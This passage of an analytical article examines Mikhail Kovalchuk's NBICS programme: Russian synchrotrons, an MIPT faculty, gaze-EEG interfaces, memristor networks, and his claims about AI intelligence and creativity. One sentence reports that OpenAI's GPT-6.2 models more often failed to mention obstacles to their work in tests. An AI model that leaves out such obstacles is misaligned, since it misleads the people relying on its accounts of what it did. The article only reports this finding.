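| PIK | Gatchina | 100-megawatt reactor with at least 25 stations | Built, but below full power in the programme's latest text |
| SKIF | Near Novosibirsk | Synchrotron with 7 stations in 2025 and up to 30 later | Built and due to start soon, according to Kovalchuk in August |
| New KISI-Kurchatov | Moscow | Replacement for the present synchrotron, with up to 30 stations | In progress |
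| RIF | Russky Island, Vladivostok | Synchrotron with 4 stations at first | In progress |
| SILA | Protvino | Synchrotron and X-ray laser with 52 stations | In progress, due at the end of December 2032 |
| Zelenograd | Moscow | Completion of a synchrotron left unfinished in Soviet times | In progress |

The programme budgets 469.3 billion roubles for these machines and related work, including cancer therapy, from 2019 to 2032. About 30% of this is "additional" federal money that officials must still find when they draw up each budget. SILA is the most exposed to cuts because most of the spending on it is still to come.

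Even if all the machines open on time, they will be useful for many things besides NBICS. The programme mentions ship and aircraft parts, welds, catalysts and microchips. It does repeat Kovalchuk's idea that technologies copied from living systems should become the new base of the economy, and it names the Kurchatov Institute as lead scientific organisation. But a Russian chemist could use SKIF without being interested in convergence.

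### The faculty at MIPT

In June 2009 Kovalchuk announced a new faculty at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, with himself as dean. Its name left out the S in NBICS, though one of its five departments was for humanities. The others were for physics, mathematics, computer science and NBIC. The first intake had 45 state-funded places, and students would do their practical work at the Kurchatov centre.

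Kovalchuk argued that universities had trained narrow specialists because employers wanted them, whereas new technologies needed people who understood several sciences. Until then, he said, Russia had offered such training only to postgraduates, in a department he ran at Moscow State University. His argument is reasonable for the kind of work the centre does. A physicist who knows some biology will ask better questions about a protein and take up less of a biologist's time. But a student who divides the same number of years among five subjects learns less of each. Kovalchuk did not discuss this, although an institute that depends on accelerator and reactor experts still needs people who know one subject in depth.

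The organisers wrongly presented the course as the world's first university training for nanotechnologists. Flinders University in Australia had begun a nanotechnology degree in 2000, and the University of Waterloo in Canada had followed in 2005. In 2013 Kovalchuk made the narrower claim that the faculty was the only NBIC faculty in the world. That may well be true, but perhaps only because nobody else had adopted the name. The mixture of subjects was new, but the practical training was not, because MIPT has sent its students to work in research institutes, including Kurchatov, since soon after the Second World War.

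MIPT later turned the faculty into an institute and added "socio-humanitarian" to its name. The abbreviation, INBICST, stands for Institute of Nano-, Bio-, Information, Cognitive and Socio-humanitarian Sciences and Technologies.

The faculty is part of a wider network. In 2019 Kovalchuk and colleagues counted 27 Kurchatov-linked university departments and training centres in Moscow and St Petersburg, and more than 400 students doing practical work or writing dissertations in Kurchatov's laboratories at one time. They also listed an institute for nuclear, nano- and biotechnologies at MEPhI, a Moscow nuclear university. These are the Kurchatov Institute's own figures, and they don't show what the students did after their training. Its 2024 performance report gives no employment data for its postgraduates, on the grounds that the law requires such data only from universities.

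The government's synchrotron programme describes a "significant shortage" of highly qualified researchers able to use these machines and lists it among the risks to the whole plan. This suggests that the network has not produced enough people, though the shortage might have been worse without Kovalchuk's departments. Yet he had been training people for the synchrotron for two decades when the programme began, and in 2019 he still presented Russia as one of the world's leaders in the field.

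### From NBICS to "nature-like"

Kovalchuk's most direct attempt to turn NBICS into national policy was the draft strategy of January 2016. Vechnaya Molodost estimated that the share of science spending it requested came to tens of billions of roubles. The money would have come from existing budgets, so other scientists stood to lose funding, and some feared that Kovalchuk had enough political influence to succeed.

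Their self-interest does not make their criticism wrong. The central term was so vague that almost anyone could apply it to their own field. At the presidential council meeting that month, the director of the Hermitage museum used "convergence" to describe the study of the Orient. Alexei Grinbaum, the philosopher who had praised some of the draft's research areas, thought French officials would hardly read past its first page because the definitions raised so many questions.

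He also thought the idea was out of date. In the United States, he said, talk of convergence had helped win money for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal funding programme, and had then faded. The initiative began before the 2002 American report, so the report can at most have helped it grow. He said Europe had never organised its research around convergence. Kovalchuk was therefore asking Russia to make its main priority a slogan that its inventors had already used for a more limited purpose and dropped.

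The label was changing in Russia too. In *Mikhail Kovalchuk*, an interview from about 2016 for the state news agency TASS, Vandenko suggested to him that the Americans had abandoned NBICS. Kovalchuk replied that he had come to convergence independently and heard only in 2006, at a conference in Switzerland, that Americans were moving in a similar direction. He added that people now more often called these technologies "nature-like", and credited the phrase to Putin. Putin made it famous, but Kovalchuk had already named "nature-like technologies and systems" as the main goal of the NBICS centre in the 2013 lecture, two years before Putin's speech at the United Nations.

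The new label, "nature-like technologies", is easier to understand than "NBICS", sounds environmentally friendly, and carries the president's authority. It also describes a type of product instead of a way of organising the sciences, so officials can support it without deciding whether fields such as physics and linguistics should merge. Russia's national science strategy included nature-like technologies as a long-term research area, and in November 2023 Putin signed a decree on developing them.

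Kovalchuk has done better with this approach than with the 2016 draft. The synchrotron programme alone averages more than 33 billion roubles a year, similar in scale to the draft's proposed funding, although it pays for machines across the country and not only for his institute. Kurchatov is also included in a second federal programme, for genetic technologies. In November 2026 the institute organised the fourth international forum on nature-like technologies in Moscow, where, according to Gritsenko (2026) in *Izvestia*, participants discussed medicine, materials for microelectronics and humanlike robots for space.

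### Outside evidence of results

The 2019 article cites papers by the centre's researchers in peer-reviewed international journals such as *Organic Electronics* and the *Journal of Applied Physics*. The papers cover particular materials and components, such as layers of semiconductor crystal. They are evidence that the laboratories do competent science, but a good materials laboratory could publish the same papers without any theory of convergence. Total output is even less informative. The page *National Research Centre "Kurchatov Institute"* on Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of scientific publications, lists 3,076 publications for the whole institute and does not separate out the NBICS centre's.

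Medical products would be stronger evidence, because doctors and patients can judge them. Kovalchuk and colleagues say they have developed dissolving pins for broken bones, coverings for burns, heart stents, artificial windpipes and drugs for several diseases, and that medicine already uses some materials of this type. But the article gives no sales, patient numbers or trial results, and surgeons elsewhere were using dissolving pins, stents and skin substitutes well before 2009. The centre's staff would need to compare their versions with those earlier products to show that the centre had added something.

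Kovalchuk and colleagues describe the first two stages of the nanotechnology strategy as a success. In April 2013, however, Russia's Audit Chamber found that Rusnano, the state company meant to build up the industry, had not performed well enough to do so, according to The Moscow Times' *Auditors Lay Into Rusnano Following Criticism by Putin* (2013). The Communist Party, a political enemy of Rusnano's head, had asked for the audit, but he accepted some of the auditors' criticism. The finding counts against the claim that the strategy succeeded, but it is weak evidence about the NBICS centre because Rusnano and the Kurchatov Institute are separate bodies.

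Kovalchuk distrusts citation counts. He told Vandenko that using them means judging Russian scientists by what the United States finds valuable, and that they damage Russian-language journals by rewarding publication in English. His objection about the journals is reasonable. Other outside measures, such as patents, licences and independent trials, would avoid that problem and suit a programme meant to produce technology.

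The synchrotron programme sets targets for patent applications and for new technologies that reach practical use. Each year the science ministry, together with the Kurchatov Institute, has to draft a progress report for the president.

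## Cognitive science and AI in the programme

Cognitive science, the C in NBICS, links the study of the human mind to the design of machines. Kovalchuk and colleagues bring brain scanners into psychology and linguistics, and they want engineers to use the results to build devices that model natural mental processes.

A physical measurement can help answer a question about language, such as whether readers interpret a sentence word by word or wait for the end. In 1980 Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard recorded voltages on the scalps of people reading sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". A negative voltage peaked about 400 milliseconds after the odd word, so readers must relate each word to its context almost at once.

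An engineer needs more than the voltage, which shows when the brain notices a mismatch but not how. Many different programs could have the same timing. Brain research has sometimes suggested a design, as when recordings from the visual cortex of cats inspired networks that recognise images. But the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came out of work on machine translation. Researchers at the Kurchatov Institute have tried to draw on the brain more directly, by reading its signals to control a computer and by imitating its synapses in hardware.

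### The eye-brain-computer interface

People can control a computer with their eyes, using a camera that tracks where they look and software that treats a long look as a click. But people also look at things they don't want to click, which engineers call the Midas touch problem. The Kurchatov centre's neurocognitive unit tried to solve it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *EEG Negativity in Fixations Used for Gaze-Based Control*, Shishkin, Nuzhdin and colleagues (2016) looked for a signal that accompanies deliberate looks but not idle ones. The psychologist Boris Velichkovsky was the team's senior member.

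Eight healthy volunteers played a puzzle game in which they lined up coloured balls on a seven-by-seven board. Each move took three deliberate looks, first at a switch beside the board, then at a ball, and then at an empty cell. To count, a look had to last half a second in some games and one second in others. Until the player looked at the switch, long looks at the balls did nothing, so the researchers could record them as spontaneous. In the half-second games, each player averaged about 155 deliberate looks at the switch and 159 spontaneous looks at balls.

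During the deliberate looks, a slow negative voltage built up at the back of the head. With the switch on the left, it averaged 5.5 microvolts, compared with 2 during spontaneous looks. But an interface has to classify each look separately, and single recordings are much noisier than averages. The team's classifier used voltages from 13 electrodes between 200 and 500 milliseconds after a look began. It rejected 90% of the spontaneous looks but detected only 38% of the deliberate looks at the switch, and it did worse on the other two steps of a move.

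The researchers chose this balance on purpose. If the computer misses a command, the user can look for longer, but a false command could be dangerous when the user is steering a robot. Even so, correctly rejecting 90% of idle looks is not enough if most long looks are idle. If ten looks in a hundred were commands, the classifier would detect about four of them and issue nine false commands. The team did this analysis afterwards on recordings, so nobody had yet used the brain signal to control anything.

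In 2019 Kovalchuk and colleagues presented the interface as a working prototype for controlling wheelchairs, artificial limbs, drones and robots, saying its algorithm was the first based on how the brain and visual system work. The 2016 paper made a narrower claim to originality. In 1996 Velichkovsky had proposed combining gaze with brain signals, and Thorsten Zander and colleagues had already used EEG to pick out deliberate looks of one or two seconds. The Kurchatov team's advance was to detect shorter looks in a more natural task.

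Later results were disappointing. When the team tried the interface live, its classifier did better than chance but raised too many false alarms, according to Ovchinnikova, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021), in *MEG-Based Detection of Voluntary Eye Fixations Used to Control a Computer*. They wondered whether EEG was too blurred, so they recorded the brain's magnetic field instead, using 25 players and a more modern classifier. Given a random pair of looks, one deliberate and one spontaneous, this classifier scored the deliberate one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That rose to 91% when they added data from after the computer had responded, but a real interface would already have clicked by then. They concluded that the method was not yet good enough for live use.

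Research has continued elsewhere. *NeuroGaze* (2025), which describes a hands-free interface for virtual reality, cites the 2016 experiment. In *Anticipation Before Action* (2026), Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues tested 28 people in Germany. Models trained on each person's own data distinguished deliberate from idle looks with 75–97% accuracy, depending on the person. The study also separated deliberate looking from the computer's response, which had gone together in the Kurchatov game because only deliberate looks made the computer respond. The signal they studied, which is closely related to the Kurchatov one, was strongest when people were only observing and expected no response. Chiossi and colleagues think it reflects uncertainty about what will happen next. If they are right, its meaning depends on the task, and an interface that treats it as a sign of intention could fail when the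 task changes.

### How a memristor network computes

The second route starts with the arithmetic of neural networks. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A network learns by adjusting its weights. Large AI models do billions of these multiplications for every word they produce, so a more efficient way of doing them would save a lot of energy.

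A memristor can store one weight. In a common type, a thin insulating layer separates two electrodes. A large enough voltage drives charged atoms into the layer, where they form a conducting thread and lower the resistance. The opposite voltage breaks the thread and raises the resistance. The resistance stays the same when the power is off, and a small voltage can read it without changing it. Engineers use the conductance, which is one divided by the resistance, as the weight.

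To compute with two inputs, engineers connect two memristors to the same output wire and apply each input as a voltage. Say the memristors have resistances of 10,000 and 20,000 ohms, and the inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. Ohm's law says that current equals voltage divided by resistance:

- the first memristor passes 0.2 ÷ 10,000 = 20 microamps;
- the second passes 0.1 ÷ 20,000 = 5 microamps.

Under Kirchhoff's current law, the current leaving a junction equals the current entering it, so the output wire carries 25 microamps. This current is the weighted sum, produced without a processor calculating it. A grid with 1,000 input wires and 1,000 output wires would do a million multiplications at once. For negative weights, designers use pairs of memristors and subtract one current from the other.

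Memristor grids save energy mainly by leaving the weights in place. An ordinary computer stores them in memory chips and moves them to a processor, which takes more energy than the arithmetic. Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying it. But converting a memristor grid's currents back into digital numbers also takes energy, and no two memristors are exactly alike, so the sums are only approximate.

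### Kurchatov's devices and larger chips elsewhere

In 2015 Vyacheslav Demin and colleagues at the Kurchatov Institute built a perceptron, the simplest kind of trainable network, with memristors made of the plastic polyaniline. It learned two logical operations, NAND and NOR. NAND, for example, gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. A single layer of weights can learn these but not XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. The next year the group solved XOR, a step towards a two-layer network.

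In *Parylene Based Memristive Devices with Multilevel Resistive Switching for Neuromorphic Applications* (2019), Minnekhanov, Emelyanov and colleagues then improved the component by using parylene, a cheap polymer that is safe inside the body and so suits Kovalchuk's interest in joining electronics to living tissue. Their best devices held at least 16 distinct resistance levels, so each could store a graded weight instead of just 0 or 1. The work owes little to brain scanning, however, because the idea of a connection that strengthens with use comes from psychology and the study of single synapses.

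The 2015 perceptron, which learned the NAND function, was close to the state of the art. That year, Mirko Prezioso and colleagues in California and New York trained a 12-by-12 grid of metal-oxide memristors to sort tiny images into three classes. But other groups then built much larger systems, which better show what the approach can do. In 2020 a team at Tsinghua University in Beijing used eight arrays of 2,048 memristors each to recognise handwritten digits with about 96% accuracy. An American-led team followed in 2022 with NeuRRAM, a chip with three million memristors. Intel's Hala Point, a neuromorphic computer announced in 2024, imitates 1.15 billion neurons with conventional transistors.

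### Kovalchuk's three stages

In a September 2026 interview with Izvestia, quoted by the regional outlet Pskov News Feed, Kovalchuk described a path from present-day electronics to a partly living computer.

1. Join a computer's working memory, which is fast but loses its contents without power, to its long-term memory.
2. Build a network of memristors that reproduces the brain "in hardware".
3. Build a computer with what he called, "as it were", living brain cells, which would be a "biomachine".

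He said that a consortium of the Kurchatov Institute and technology companies had already combined the two types of memory and cut electricity use by orders of magnitude. Pskov News Feed's account does not identify the device, the companies or the baseline for the saving. A saving of that size is possible for a task that consists mostly of moving data, but much less likely for a whole computer. Intel began selling a product based on the same idea in 2019. Its Optane modules kept their data without power but fitted into the slots for working memory. Intel announced in 2022 that it was closing the business.

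For the second stage, Kovalchuk said that scientists now know how the brain is structured and can recreate its synaptic structure. Scientists know the general principles, but nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion synapses. In 2024 researchers published the full diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Even a full diagram would not give the strength of every connection. A memristor network can therefore copy how synapses work in general, which may be enough for an efficient computer, but it can't yet reproduce a human brain.

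Computers that use living cells already exist. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that human and mouse neurons on a chip had improved at the video game *Pong*, and in 2025 the company began selling a computer with living human neurons. Kovalchuk said similar work was under way at his institute. Cells need food, warmth and protection from infection, and they die, so it is unclear whether such a computer would outperform a memristor chip at anything useful.

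### Comparing the brain with a computer

Kovalchuk's main reason for copying the brain is its low energy use. The 2019 article put this at no more than 30 watts, compared with tens of megawatts for a supercomputer. In November 2026 he told Vesti that the brain uses only 10 watts.

The human brain uses about 20 watts by the usual estimate. It accounts for roughly a fifth of a resting adult's energy use, and a fifth of 2,000 kilocalories a day is 19 watts. So the older figure was a safe upper limit, and the newer one is about half the true value. The supercomputer figure was somewhat high for 2019, when the fastest machine, Summit, used about 10 megawatts, but El Capitan, which became the fastest in 2024, uses about 30 megawatts, as much as 1.5 million brains.

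Kovalchuk and colleagues also say that all the world's computers together are less efficient than one average person's brain. Whether this is true depends on the task. A phone does billions of multiplications a second on a few watts, while most people need several seconds for one. But the brain uses far less energy to learn. Running at 20 watts, it uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years, while David Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took nearly 1,300.

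Once trained, an AI model can use less energy than a human brain on the same task. Someone who spends ten minutes drafting a letter uses about 3.3 watt-hours in the brain alone. At Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt, ten prompts would use 2.4 watt-hours. Millions of people can also share one trained model, whereas every person has to learn separately. The brain is still an excellent guide for designing a robot that must learn quickly on a small battery, but Kovalchuk's comparison doesn't show that computers waste energy at everything they do.

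### Were computers built wrongly?

Kovalchuk told RIA Novosti in August 2026 that AI shows how wrongly people have built computers. He compared them to the incandescent bulbs that once made passengers sweat in lifts, presumably because such bulbs turn most of their electricity into heat. A few days earlier, RIA Novosti had quoted him as saying that the builders of solid-state electronics 60 years ago thought they were copying the brain, but did not know how it processes information. This is partly true, since John von Neumann compared the parts of an electronic computer to neurons in his 1945 plan for one. But the inventors of the transistor mainly wanted a better amplifier for telephones.

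The best argument for Kovalchuk's view is that ordinary chips separate memory from the processor. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. To answer a single user, an ordinary chip may have to read all of this from memory for every word. A designer building a machine only for this job would not choose to move so much data.

But "wrongly" is too strong. Separate memory lets the same computer run payroll software and then a new AI model, and researchers needed that flexibility to discover which networks worked. Engineers have also reduced the time and energy spent moving data by putting memory closer to the processor and using each reading of the weights to answer many users. Better software helps too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.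 Memristors could still be better for models that rarely change.

### Is AI getting less intelligent?

In a documentary that Vesti reported on in September 2026, Kovalchuk said that the "IQ" of AI had begun to fall. He argued that clever, educated people invented AI but mediocre programmers now work on it, and that it reflects their level. He based this on some notes he had come across somewhere, but called the conclusion 100% certain.

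New versions of a model sometimes get worse at particular things. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work in two tests. A user who relied on the affected ability could reasonably say that the model had declined.

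The overall trend, however, is strongly upward. In *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points above the previous best. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, the best models scored under 1% in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

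Kovalchuk's explanation is also wrong about how these systems learn. Programmers write the training procedure, but the model gets most of its abilities from data and from practice on tasks. Even older systems could outperform the people who made them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and none of its programmers could have done so.

### Can AI invent anything new?

Kovalchuk added that AI can do only what people have taught it and cannot think up anything new. Ada Lovelace made much the same point about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine in 1843. The modern argument for this view is that a language model learns from what people have written, so an answer that looks original may be a rearrangement of its sources. People also usually choose the problem and decide whether the answer matters.

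Mathematics is a good place to test this, because a proof of an open problem cannot already be in the training data. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. The documentary came out four months after the proof.

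It was not an isolated success. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis by djbinder (December 2026), found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the models were not just searching for exceptions. If combining known methods into a new proof doesn't count as invention, much of human mathematics doesn't either.

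Kovalchuk called AI unique for average tasks but said that countries should still train creative people, because progress depends on them alone. Progress no longer depends on them alone, but his advice to train them holds up better. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), signed by 25 Fields medallists, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that the real goal of mathematics is understanding. People who can judge and explain what AI has found are still useful, even if they did not find it.

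Kovalchuk takes no position on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, in his 2019 article or his reported 2026 remarks on AI. In the article, he warns about people using technology to interfere with other people's minds and control them, but he does not discuss how anyone would control an anthropomorphic machine that acted against its makers' wishes.
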